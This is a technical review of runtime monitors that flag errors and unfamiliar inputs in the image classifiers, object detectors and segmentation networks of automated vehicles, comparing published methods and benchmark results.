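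These monitors grew out of formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check software. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) presents the wider subject from that viewpoint. The monitor can determine exactly whether a value is inside the recorded range, but this does not establish whether the label is correct, because values can fall inside the range when the label is wrong and outside it when the label is right.

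### No score leads everywhere

Wang and Xiao's comparison uses OpenOOD, a shared benchmark with fixed datasets and evaluation code. The table gives AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images in each of their eight settings. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the best average rank.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar group | Top softmax | Energy | CADRef | Best score |
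|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.890 | k-nearest neighbours, 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.796 | LogitGap, 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.856 | CADRef, 0.856 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.796 | Scale, 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.915 | ViM, 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.835 | CADRef, 0.835 |
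| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.955 | CADRef, 0.955 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.963 | Scale, 0.965 |

Five methods lead at least one setting. CADRef leads three but falls below plain softmax on the near group for CIFAR-100. Scale, which rescales the features before scoring, is best on both ImageNet-1K groups. On the near group for CIFAR-10 its AUROC is only 0.826, and catching 95% of the unfamiliar images means rejecting 80.5% of the familiar ones. (Wang and Xiao did not run k-nearest neighbours or ViM, which combines features with logits, on ImageNet-1K.)

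More computation did not always give a better result. RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the features, had the worst average rank, even though classification was three to almost five times slower with it than with the softmax score. The ranking includes a variant of Mahalanobis distance but leaves out the plain version, ODIN and GradNorm.

Retraining the classifier produces larger gains, but again no method is best overall. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that retrain the classifier with methods that leave it unchanged, also on OpenOOD. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to have low confidence on a set of example outliers, had the best average AUROC on near groups, at 0.893 compared with 0.839 for plain softmax. On far groups it averaged 0.888, slightly below the 0.895 of k-nearest neighbours, which needs no retraining.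 Training on one set of outliers may not lower the classifier's confidence on others.

RankOOD uses the classifier's ranking of all the classes, which the top score ignores. Images of one class tend to produce the same runners-up. For an image of a cyclist, these might usually be "pedestrian" and then "car", so a different order is suspicious. RankOOD retrains the classifier to make these orders more consistent. It averaged 0.854 on near groups, second to outlier exposure. It does not train the classifier on outliers, but it uses some unfamiliar validation images to set the weights in its score.

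RankOOD reached an AUROC of 0.853 on the near group for ImageNet-200, the best in its own comparison. Without retraining, CADRef reached 0.856 in Wang and Xiao's tests, though it rejected slightly more of the familiar images at 95% recall (53.0% against 50.1%). These small gaps are not strong evidence for either method, especially since the two papers' results for the same variant of Mahalanobis distance differ by 0.036 on the near group for CIFAR-10.

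The papers also describe opposite conventions for the false positive rate, but both report 48.17% for the softmax score on the near group for CIFAR-10, and many of their other figures match. Wang and Xiao measure the rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images. They took this convention from the evaluation code, so it probably applies to both sets of figures.

All eight settings measure unfamiliarity rather than wrong answers, and none is a driving dataset. They are a stronger reason to try several scores on the vehicle's own data than to choose CADRef.

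### Traffic signs

In traffic-sign recognition, a detector finds the sign and a classifier names it, so a wrong name can give the vehicle the wrong speed limit. Many studies use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. The groups led by Cheng and by Henzinger both tested their monitors on it.

Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, combined several monitors to detect when a classifier is wrong. They assigned the monitors to known weaknesses of neural networks. The monitors covered adversarial changes to the image, confidence scores and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the answer. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that a system's own limitations can cause even when no part is broken.

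A second model, the meta-model, takes the monitors' outputs and predicts whether the conditions are likely to cause an error. This allows one signal to correct another. For instance, a classifier may be highly confident in "stop sign" while the saliency map highlights a tree beside the sign. A confidence threshold alone would accept the answer, but a meta-model can learn that this combination suggests an error.

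The tests used a five-layer classifier, the YOLOv2 detector, two public collections of German traffic signs and simulated 3D driving scenes. Hacker and Seewig reported that the combined monitor handled unfamiliar inputs, adversarial changes and ordinary errors on familiar signs, and outperformed existing monitors. The result supports combining signals, but the classifier was small by current standards. A meta-model, like other monitors trained on known failures, may also miss new kinds of error.

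A carmaker that buys its sign recogniser from a supplier may be unable to inspect the network. *Online Black-Box Confidence Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the customer often receives only the final output. If that output is just a label, the monitor cannot use any of the scores in the first table. It can still change the image slightly and check whether the label changes, but every check requires another run of the recogniser.

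Later work has tested larger sets of signs and more realistic faults. *Diagnostic Benchmark for Traffic Sign Recognition* introduces TS-1M, which combines public datasets with images from the web and covers 454 classes of sign. The benchmark tests classifiers rather than monitors, but training a classifier on more classes should reduce the number of signs that are unfamiliar to it.

In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) added simulated camera failures to images from two public datasets. They compared five strategies, including training on altered images, removing noise, detecting corrupted images and detecting misclassifications. The two kinds of detector caught a very large share of the images the classifier would have misread, but they also rejected some it would have read correctly.

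Those unnecessary rejections matter because misread signs are rare. Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 crops, and a monitor catches 95 of them while rejecting 5% of the correct ones. The monitor then rejects 495 correct crops, so 84% of its alarms are false. A single false alarm is fairly harmless because the vehicle can often wait for another frame before acting on a sign. Waiting does not help with a dirty lens or a broken camera, which can spoil every frame until the sign has passed.

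## How can a monitor catch an object detector's mistakes?

An object detector can draw a wrong box or miss an object. A wrong box comes with features, a label and a confidence score, so a monitor can score it much as it would score an image crop given to a classifier. To catch a missed object, the monitor has to judge the whole frame, because there is no box to score. Researchers have mostly worked on the two problems separately, with different methods and test sets.

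Both problems can start at the same step. A detector first gives each candidate region an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains any object. It discards low-scoring regions as background, then classifies the rest and adjusts their boxes. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, find this logic in three types of detector. Faster R-CNN uses two stages, the YOLO family processes the image in one pass, and RT-DETR uses a transformer.

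If the dog in the street gets a low objectness score, the detector leaves it out of its output; otherwise, it has to label the dog as one of its known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for unknown objects, found that objects resembling the known classes are easier to localise than very different ones, but more often mislabelled. A monitor that only scores boxes can therefore miss some of the most unfamiliar objects.

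### Training on invented outliers

An object detector can confidently give a known label to an object outside its training classes. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images with no moose class, and the detector gave a moose a confident label. The rest of such an image may be ordinary, so one score for the whole image would be ambiguous. Du and colleagues therefore score each box separately.

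Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) teaches the detector about unknown objects without showing it any. During training, VOS collects the features of the boxes in each class and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, as in Mahalanobis distance. VOS then draws random feature vectors from each distribution and keeps only the unlikely ones. Suppose one feature averages 10 for cars, with a standard deviation of 2. VOS would discard a draw of 11, which is typical of cars, but could keep a draw of 16 as a virtual outlier. Because the outliers are feature vectors, VOS doesn't have to generate realistic images, which is difficult.

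The detector learns to separate the outliers from real objects by their energy. Some classes are much more common than others, so each class k gets a learned weight wₖ:

E = −log Σ wₖ exp(zₖ)

A small network φ then converts the energy into the probability that the box contains a known object:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

Training adds a penalty for errors in this probability to the detector's usual losses for labels and box positions.

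Du and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of the boxes on known objects, then measured the share of boxes on unknown objects that also passed (the FPR95 that counts familiar cases as positive). With BDD100K as the known data and OpenImages photographs as the unknown data, this share was 55.0% for plain energy, 37.1% for the best earlier method and 35.5% for VOS. With a different backbone, VOS reached 27.2%, so most of the improvement over the best earlier method on this driving dataset came with the change of backbone. With the same backbone, VOS improved more on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, where the share fell from 57.4% to 51.3%. VOS did not reduce the detector's accuracy in either case, but it requires retraining the detector.

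### Reading the layers that react

In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) left the detector unchanged and looked for layers that react strongly to unfamiliar input. They chose four layers of the ResNet-50 backbone that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages and variances measured on the training data, so the rescaled values can become abnormally large if new data have different averages.

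For each box, SAFE crops the matching region from all four sets of activations, condenses each crop into a vector and joins the vectors. A small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. To train that network, Wilson and colleagues added slight noise, chosen to increase the detector's loss, to ordinary training images. The network learned to distinguish objects in the altered images from the same objects in the clean ones.

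This training contains no new classes, so the network is not guaranteed to recognise a moose as unfamiliar. The results were still much better than those of VOS, with the acceptance rate on the OpenImages test falling from 48.3% to 17.7%.

### Boxes in feature space

In 2024, Changshun Wu, Weicheng He and colleagues introduced box abstraction monitors (BAM) for object detection, applying the idea behind Outside-the-Box. The "box" is the set of activation ranges, not the rectangle drawn around an object.

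As with classifiers, one set of ranges per class can be too loose. Suppose two features of cars cluster around (1, 9) for side views and (9, 1) for rear views. A single set of ranges that covers both clusters also accepts (9, 9), which resembles neither. Cheng and colleagues describe how to sort the training features into clusters and give each cluster its own, narrower ranges.

The boxes also need some margin, because a new image of a car will rarely fall within the recorded ranges. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), which applies the same kind of monitor to language models, widens each box by a multiple of each feature's standard deviation, chosen so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The monitor treats an input as suspicious only if it falls outside every box, and checking this only requires comparing the input's features with the stored minimums and maximums.

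A plain box gives a yes-or-no result. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) extends the idea to a distance-based score and uses features from convolutional layers as well as the final layer.

All these monitors rely on the detector's own features. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* uses a separate model, a text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The generator repaints the boxed region to match the predicted label, and an inconsistency between the two models suggests that the object is unknown. Because the two models are trained differently, they may not make the same mistakes. However, repainting a region takes far more computation than checking a set of ranges.

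### Known objects in the "unknown" test set

An acceptance rate is meaningful only if the "unknown" test images contain no known objects. Du and colleagues report that they checked their images for this by hand. He and colleagues rechecked the OpenImages part with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories and found 220 objects from known classes in 104 of the 1,852 images. These objects made up 12.8% of the objects found by the detector trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.8% of those found by the one trained on BDD100K.

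Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on the "unknown" images, and 13 of them contain real cars with the correct label. A monitor correctly accepts those 13 and wrongly accepts 30 of the other 87. The test counts all 100 boxes as unknown objects, so it gives an acceptance rate of 43%, but the true rate for unknown objects is 30 out of 87, or 34%.

In the real tests, the faulty images raised the acceptance rate by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K. Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE on the same OpenImages test set. If known objects made up a similar share of their detector's boxes, SAFE may have correctly accepted most of the 17.7% that it seemed to accept wrongly.

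The images of known objects have the opposite fault, because some contain unlabelled unknown objects, such as camels and penguins. If the detector puts a box around a camel and the monitor rejects it, the test counts the rejection as a mistake. He and colleagues estimate that the BDD100K test images contain 8,129 unknown objects and 185,945 known ones, so 4.2% of the total are unknown. For PASCAL VOC, the figures are 746 and 12,648, or 5.6%.

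Those shares matter because the threshold can reject at most 5% of the boxes on these images. If the detector boxed every unknown object, even a perfect monitor's correct rejections would use up most or all of that 5%. The usual procedure would then loosen the threshold, and more unknown objects would pass.

Unusual examples of known classes can loosen the threshold too. Some birds in PASCAL VOC have such rare shapes or colours that a monitor scores them as more suspicious than most unknown objects. He et al. removed such outliers and compared seven scores on YOLO, with PASCAL VOC as the known data and OpenImages as the unknown data. The table gives the share of unknown objects accepted.

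| Score | With atypical known objects | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Energy | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Maximum logit | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Scale | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| BAM | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 53.8% | 44.7% |

Removing these outliers makes the test easier but, unlike removing mislabelled images, does not correct an error. An oddly shaped bird is still correctly labelled as a bird, and a vehicle will meet unusual pedestrians. He et al. sensibly recommend reporting both figures.

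The choice of detector also matters. On the same pair of datasets, the plain energy score accepted 58.7% of unknown objects in Du and colleagues' test with Faster R-CNN and 93.1% here. A ranking of monitors on one detector may therefore not hold for another.

### Teaching the detector to ignore unknown objects

He and colleagues built two cleaner test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects that resemble the known classes and one with very different objects or none. They then tried to reduce the detector's mistakes by collecting about 2,000 images of objects similar to the known classes and continuing to train the detector for 20 epochs, treating those objects as background. This teaches the detector to give unknown objects a low objectness score.

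The table shows how many boxes detectors trained on BDD100K drew on the similar objects. The ideal count in this test is zero. The filter is a k-nearest-neighbour monitor.

| Detector | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |

For all three detectors, retraining removed more boxes than the filter did. For YOLOv10, retraining reduced accuracy on known objects by only about one percentage point. The final count of 80 comes from a filter threshold set without the atypical known objects. When the threshold was set with those objects included, the filter accepted 69.9% of the 133 remaining boxes, which would leave 93.

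The method can also target a specific misclassification. One detector often labelled horses as pedestrians, producing more than 1,000 false pedestrians on the test images. Retraining with 100 horse images reduced the number to about 300.

Fewer false pedestrian detections should reduce needless braking, but a horse on the road is an obstacle whatever its label. A detector that treats the horse as background returns no box, so it misses the horse instead of mislabelling it. The test counts every box on an unknown object as an error, so a detector scores better by missing the horse than by mislabelling it. A vehicle that uses such a detector would need another way to detect obstacles, such as one that does not depend on recognising their class.

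### Predicting how well the detector is doing

Monitors for missed objects often began with the detector's overall performance on a frame. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the detector's boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each step down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

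Computing mAP requires the correct boxes, which a vehicle does not have. In 2021, Quazi Marufur Rahman, Niko Sünderhauf and Feras Dayoub trained a small network to infer a low mAP from a detector's activations. The last layer of the backbone produces a stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels. Their method takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel, joins these numbers into one vector and passes it to the network. A later version used several layers and a sequence of frames.

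*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with a monitor that uses the full activation maps. The maps preserve where in the image each activation occurred, which three statistics per channel discard. The monitor first sets the weakest activations to zero, on the theory that they are mostly a distraction. A ResNet-18 network then searches the result for patterns linked to errors. The monitor worked best with 75% of the activations removed on BDD100K and 90% on KITTI, a smaller set of street scenes from Karlsruhe.

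The monitor needs examples of the detector failing. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the detector on one part of each dataset, then ran it on a second part and recorded its activations and errors. They counted a frame as an error if the detector's mAP on it was below 0.5. They trained the monitor on these records and tested it on a third part. The monitor therefore learned from errors on images that were new to the detector, which should be closer to the errors the detector makes on the road.

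The table compares the two monitors on three detectors. The miss rate is the share of error frames that the monitor did not flag at its chosen threshold.

| Dataset | Detector | Statistics: AUROC | Statistics: miss rate | Processed maps: AUROC | Processed maps: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | FCOS | 0.837 | 0.198 | 0.810 | 0.107 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.825 | 0.350 | 0.768 | 0.168 |
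| BDD100K | YOLOv8 | 0.769 | 0.321 | 0.818 | 0.326 |
| KITTI | FCOS | 0.832 | 0.316 | 0.841 | 0.490 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.840 | 0.430 | 0.830 | 0.355 |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.901 | 0.207 | 0.920 | 0.083 |

Each monitor had the higher AUROC in three of the six settings, but the one using processed maps had a lower miss rate in four. Keeping the full maps therefore does not reliably improve monitoring, even though they contain much more information.

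Neither monitor transferred well between datasets. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained the statistics monitor on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC for FCOS and Faster R-CNN fell to between 0.575 and 0.657. The monitor based on processed maps scored between 0.433 and 0.640, sometimes worse than chance. The statistics may transfer better because they retain fewer details of particular scenes. Even so, an engineer could not assume that either trained monitor would still work in a new city.

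### How an average hides a missed cyclist

Suppose a frame contains ten vehicles, a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the detector misses only the cyclist and draws no false boxes. Yatbaz and colleagues merged the original classes into "vehicle" and "people", so the pedestrian and the cyclist both count as "people".

Average precision is 1 for vehicles and about 0.5 for people, because the detector found only one of the two people. The mAP is therefore about 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the frame is labelled correct and the monitor is trained to treat similar frames as correct. Yatbaz and colleagues found a case like this in KITTI, where a frame was labelled "no error" although the detector had missed a cyclist, which could have led to a crash.

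Averaging can also make a less important miss look serious. If the only pedestrian in a frame is far away and the detector misses them, average precision for people drops to zero. The frame may then count as an error even though the detector found every nearby vehicle.

The threshold that defines an error is a compromise. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 reduced the monitor's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.638, although the detector and the type of monitor stayed the same. A monitor's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to label its test frames.

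Later monitors stopped using the average and labelled a frame an error if the detector missed at least one object. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) made this change for lidar, and Keser and Knoll use the same principle for cameras. Under this rule, missing a cyclist always makes the frame an error, but a frame with a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path gets the same label as one with a missed parked car in the distance.

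### Combining layers with attention

Earlier layers of a backbone tend to preserve fine detail, which may help reveal a missed small object, while later layers represent more of the scene's meaning. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll introduced Layer Feature Attention, a monitor that learns how to combine these layers.

The monitor takes four vectors of averaged activations, one from each stage of a ResNet-50 backbone, containing 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. It converts them to the same length, using a separate learned transformation for each, and then adds a learned code to each that identifies its stage.

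Next, the monitor adds a fifth vector, called the classification token, to collect information from the other four. A transformer block compares the token with each layer's vector and calculates attention weights:

α = softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

Here q is a vector computed from the token, K holds a vector for each item in the sequence, and d is the dimension of these vectors. A layer gets a larger weight when its vector closely matches q. The block uses the weights to mix information from the layers into the token. A two-layer network then uses the token to predict whether the detector missed anything.

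The detector does not change during this training. Keser and Knoll weight the errors because frames with a missed object can be much rarer or much more common than frames without one. They tested the monitor with Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector, and compared it with three others. One supposedly uses the detector's confidence scores, one uses the last layer's activations unchanged, and one first sets the weak activations to zero.

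| Dataset and detector | Measure | Confidence | Last layer | Last layer, processed | Layer Feature Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | AUROC | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| | Miss rate | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | AUROC | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| | Miss rate | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0.456 | 0.199 |
| BDD100K, DETR | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.805 |
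| | Miss rate | 0.419 | 0.333 | 0.388 | 0.132 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | AUROC | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| | Miss rate | 0.165 | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.031 |

Layer Feature Attention has the highest AUROC in all four settings, although its lead on BDD100K is small. With DETR on KITTI, it also has by far the worst miss rate of the activation monitors, missing 21% of error frames compared with 6% for the last layer alone. The rankings can differ because AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while a monitor in a vehicle has to use a single threshold. Keser and Knoll attribute the difference in ranking to an imbalance between error and no-error frames. A different threshold might reduce the misses but cause more false alarms.

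On BDD100K, the confidence monitor has a higher AUROC than either last-layer monitor, for both detectors. However, it may not use only confidence scores. Keser and Knoll say it does and call it "SF", for softmax features, but they cite Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, whose method uses statistics of activations, and Yatbaz and colleagues use the same initials for "statistical features". If the monitor does use only confidence scores, its results might suggest that reading activations is not worthwhile unless a monitor combines several layers. If it actually used activation statistics, its good results on BDD100K would fit the earlier comparison, in which those statistics often beat the full last-layer maps.

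A further experiment with Faster R-CNN on KITTI suggests that using several layers and using attention both help. The last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.793. Averaging the four transformed vectors, without attention, gave 0.820. Attention raised this to 0.842 and reduced the miss rate from 0.278 to 0.199.

Some of the monitor's apparent false alarms may be correct. In one KITTI frame, the detector correctly found distant unlabelled vehicles, and in another it found an unlabelled bicycle. The monitor predicted an error in both frames. Keser and Knoll suggest that the monitor may be sensitive to gaps in the labels, though two selected images are weak evidence. The images do show that incomplete labels can affect the measured performance of a failure monitor, just as they affect tests with unknown objects.

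### Following lidar activations over time

A pedestrian may disappear behind a van over several frames. A monitor that examines each frame separately cannot use the earlier ones. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a short sequence of frames helps a monitor find objects that the detector missed in lidar data.

Their monitor reads the activations of CenterPoint, a detector that locates the centres of objects before working out their boxes. Storing complete activation maps for several frames would take a lot of memory, so TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers:

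- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the maximum
- the 5th percentile
- the 95th percentile

The best version of TRIM reads two blocks of the backbone, with 128 and 256 channels. It computes five statistics for each of these 384 channels, giving 1,920 numbers per frame. It feeds the numbers from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters along the sequence. These filters use only the current and past frames. The network outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame.

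Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 22,507 frames from nuScenes, a collection of urban driving scenes. They tested it on 6,019 others, of which 918 contained a missed object. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

Using four frames instead of one gave a small improvement in this test. AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.704, and the false alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 0.818 to 0.759. At the default threshold of 0.5, the four-frame version caught fewer errors, with recall falling from 0.735 to 0.661, but it also raised false alarms on fewer of the good frames (37.0%, down from 47.3%). This threshold puts the two versions at different points in the trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms, so these figures do not show that either is better at every setting.

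In a version that also used a third layer, increasing the history from two frames to eight barely raised the AUROC, from 0.694 to 0.697. The false alarm rate at 95% recall improved more, falling from 0.798 to 0.774.

The same version could also predict errors ahead of time, with an AUROC of 0.697 at half a second and 0.687 at 1.5 seconds. Missed objects often stay missed, though, so a monitor that recognises a current error may predict the next one without detecting any early warning.

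### Why confidence did worse than chance

TRIM's simplest baseline uses the highest confidence score in each frame and treats a low value as suspicious. Its AUROC was 0.436, so more often than not it ranked a random good frame as more suspicious than a random bad one. Averaging the scores over four frames lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.423.

Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects. Suppose a busy street has twelve cars and a pedestrian whom the detector misses. At least one of the twelve cars is likely to have a very high score, perhaps 0.95. A quiet road may contain a single distant car, which the detector finds correctly with a score of 0.60. The baseline rates the quiet road as more likely to contain a mistake, because missing the pedestrian does not lower the busy street's maximum score.

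Reversing the baseline would give an AUROC of 0.564, but it would then mostly be a crude measure of how crowded the scene is. That might help a little, since the detector has more objects to miss in a crowded scene, but it would not identify the detector's errors within equally crowded scenes.

Crowding may also help explain why the earlier lidar monitors look so much better than TRIM. On nuScenes with CenterPoint, the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.933. That study's error rule covered objects all around the vehicle and required at least 70% overlap between the predicted and real boxes, whereas TRIM's rule covers only a forward corridor and has a 3-metre tolerance. A broader, stricter rule will label many busy frames as errors, and a monitor may be able to recognise busy frames easily.

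The earlier study also used full activation maps for its best results. Its version with pooled statistics reached 0.732, much closer to TRIM's 0.704, so losing spatial information could explain some of the difference. The two studies differ in both labels and inputs, and their results do not show how much each mattered.

TRIM, Layer Feature Attention and the earlier monitors that assess whole frames can indicate that the detector has probably missed something, but not what it missed or where. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a 2021 alternative by Yang and colleagues that uses the input image to predict which individual objects the detector is likely to miss. Locating the likely miss would give the vehicle more options, such as slowing down for one part of the road.

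### Which layers help

Many early activation monitors read the last layer of the backbone, but the lidar results give good reason to use data from an earlier stage. In the 2024 lidar study, Yatbaz and colleagues compared the last layer, a middle layer and the processed point cloud before it enters the backbone. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| Input to the monitor | KITTI, PointPillars | nuScenes, CenterPoint |
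|---|---|---|
| Processed point cloud | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 |

The last layer was the weakest single input for both detectors. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of lidar data. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser pulses, and later layers, which have lower spatial resolution, can lose evidence that earlier layers still contain.

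TRIM supports the same general conclusion. Its false alarm rates below are again for 95% recall.

| Layers read by TRIM | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First backbone block | 0.661 | 0.838 |
| Second backbone block | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Neck, after the backbone | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Both backbone blocks | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| Both blocks and the neck | 0.692 | 0.827 |

Adding the neck, which combines features from the backbone, made the monitor worse, apparently because the extra values added more noise than useful information. The two lidar studies differ on which single layer works best. The earlier one got its best CenterPoint result from the first backbone block, while TRIM did better with the second.

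For cameras, the useful information seems to lie in somewhat later layers. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, Layer Feature Attention gave half of its weight to the second of the four backbone stages. On BDD100K, it gave 67% to the third. It gave almost none to the first stage on either dataset. BDD100K has more varied weather and lighting, and Keser and Knoll suggest that later features are less sensitive to such changes in appearance.

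This camera evidence is weaker than the lidar evidence because attention weights show how the monitor mixed the layers, but not how well it would work without one of them. The lidar studies compared layers more directly, by training and testing monitors on different layers. "Early" and "late" also mean different things in different networks, since CenterPoint's backbone has two blocks and ResNet-50 has four stages. An engineer adding a monitor to a new detector would therefore do better to test several of its layers than to copy the choice from another detector.

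## How can a monitor find the wrong regions in a segmented image?

A monitor for semantic segmentation usually outputs an error map, with a suspicion score for every pixel. Unlike the frame-level monitors for missed objects, it can show where the segmentation is wrong. If the network labels the dog as road, the map should be bright on the dog and dark everywhere else.

However, a planner cannot use two million separate pixel scores. The monitor has to group the pixels into regions so that the planner receives the size and location of each one.

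### From pixels to regions

The monitor usually flags every pixel whose score is above a threshold, joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards very small regions. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) also limits the search to the road and a margin around it.

The threshold is hard to choose. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues) points out that scoring pixels individually often produces fragments and many false alarms. A high threshold may split the dog into a separate head and tail, while a low one may also flag patches of shadow beside it.

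Averaging the scores over the whole frame would avoid this problem, but small objects would barely change the average. An unknown object of 2,000 pixels fills about 0.1% of a 1024 by 2048 pixel image. If the object's pixels score 0.90 and all the others score 0.05, the object raises the frame's average from 0.0500 to 0.0508. A few more shadows might raise it to 0.06, a change about 12 times as large.

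Averaging over smaller patches preserves more of the signal. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels averages 0.47 if it contains the whole object, but only 0.15 if the object is split equally between four such patches. Smith and Ferrie (2026) test both patch-level and image-level pooling in *U-SEG* because they want to identify whole images that contain errors or unknown objects.

### Confidence at every pixel

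The simplest monitor scores each pixel as a separate classification, using a measure such as the top softmax probability or the entropy. It needs no extra training, but it produces false alarms at the borders between objects.

Along a kerb, a segmentation network may give road and pavement each a probability near 0.5, although nothing unknown is there. A single pixel may cover some of both, and the network computes many of its features on a grid coarser than the image, which blurs the border further. If the uncertain strip is 1,000 pixels long and 4 wide, it contains 4,000 suspicious pixels, twice as many as the object in the example.

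A network can also be highly confident about an unknown object. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows one confidently labelling a tiger as a person.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), an early comparison, found that scores designed for classifying images did poorly on street scenes. Its main measure was average precision over pixels. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of unknown pixels, about 14% in the anomaly set and 0.3% in the road obstacle set. The top softmax probability reached 28.0% on anomalies and 15.7% on obstacles. Running several networks as an ensemble did not reliably help, reaching only 17.7% on anomalies and 1.1% on obstacles.

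### Redrawing the image from its labels

Resynthesis tests whether the labels match what the camera recorded. The segmentation network first labels the image. A generator then creates a new street scene from the labels alone, and a comparison network looks for places where the content of the two images differs.

If the segmentation network labels the dog as road, the generator draws road where the dog was, and the comparison shows a difference. The comparison network has to ignore harmless differences, such as the colour of a car or the pattern on a wall, which the generator cannot infer from the labels. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo et al., 2026) notes that such methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

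In the 2021 comparison, resynthesis reached an average precision of 52.3% on anomalies and 37.2% on obstacles, about twice the softmax figures. A variant for obstacles reached 52.6% by erasing parts of the road, filling them in from their surroundings and comparing the result with the original.

The same reasoning should apply to an ordinary mistake, such as a known car labelled as road. Resynthesis would work less well for a bus labelled as a truck, because the two look similar when redrawn. Chan and colleagues tested only unknown objects and obstacles, so their results do not show how well resynthesis finds ordinary mistakes.

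### Training with pasted objects

Researchers can also train a network to give uncertain predictions for unfamiliar objects. They cut objects out of a general photo collection, such as COCO, and paste them into street scenes. They then train the network to give the pasted pixels a high suspicion score, or to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes at those pixels, while labelling the rest of the scene as usual.

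Training on outliers gave the best results in 2021. A network trained to give high-entropy predictions on images from outside its own dataset reached 85.5% on anomalies and 85.1% on obstacles. This approach needs real examples of unfamiliar objects, while virtual outlier synthesis, a method for detectors, generates artificial feature vectors.

The network might learn to recognise signs of pasting, such as a sharp outline or the wrong lighting. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasted objects usually have textures that never occur in the street scenes, so a network can also learn to look for strange textures. It may then overlook a traffic cone in the driving lane, because cones are a normal sight at the roadside.

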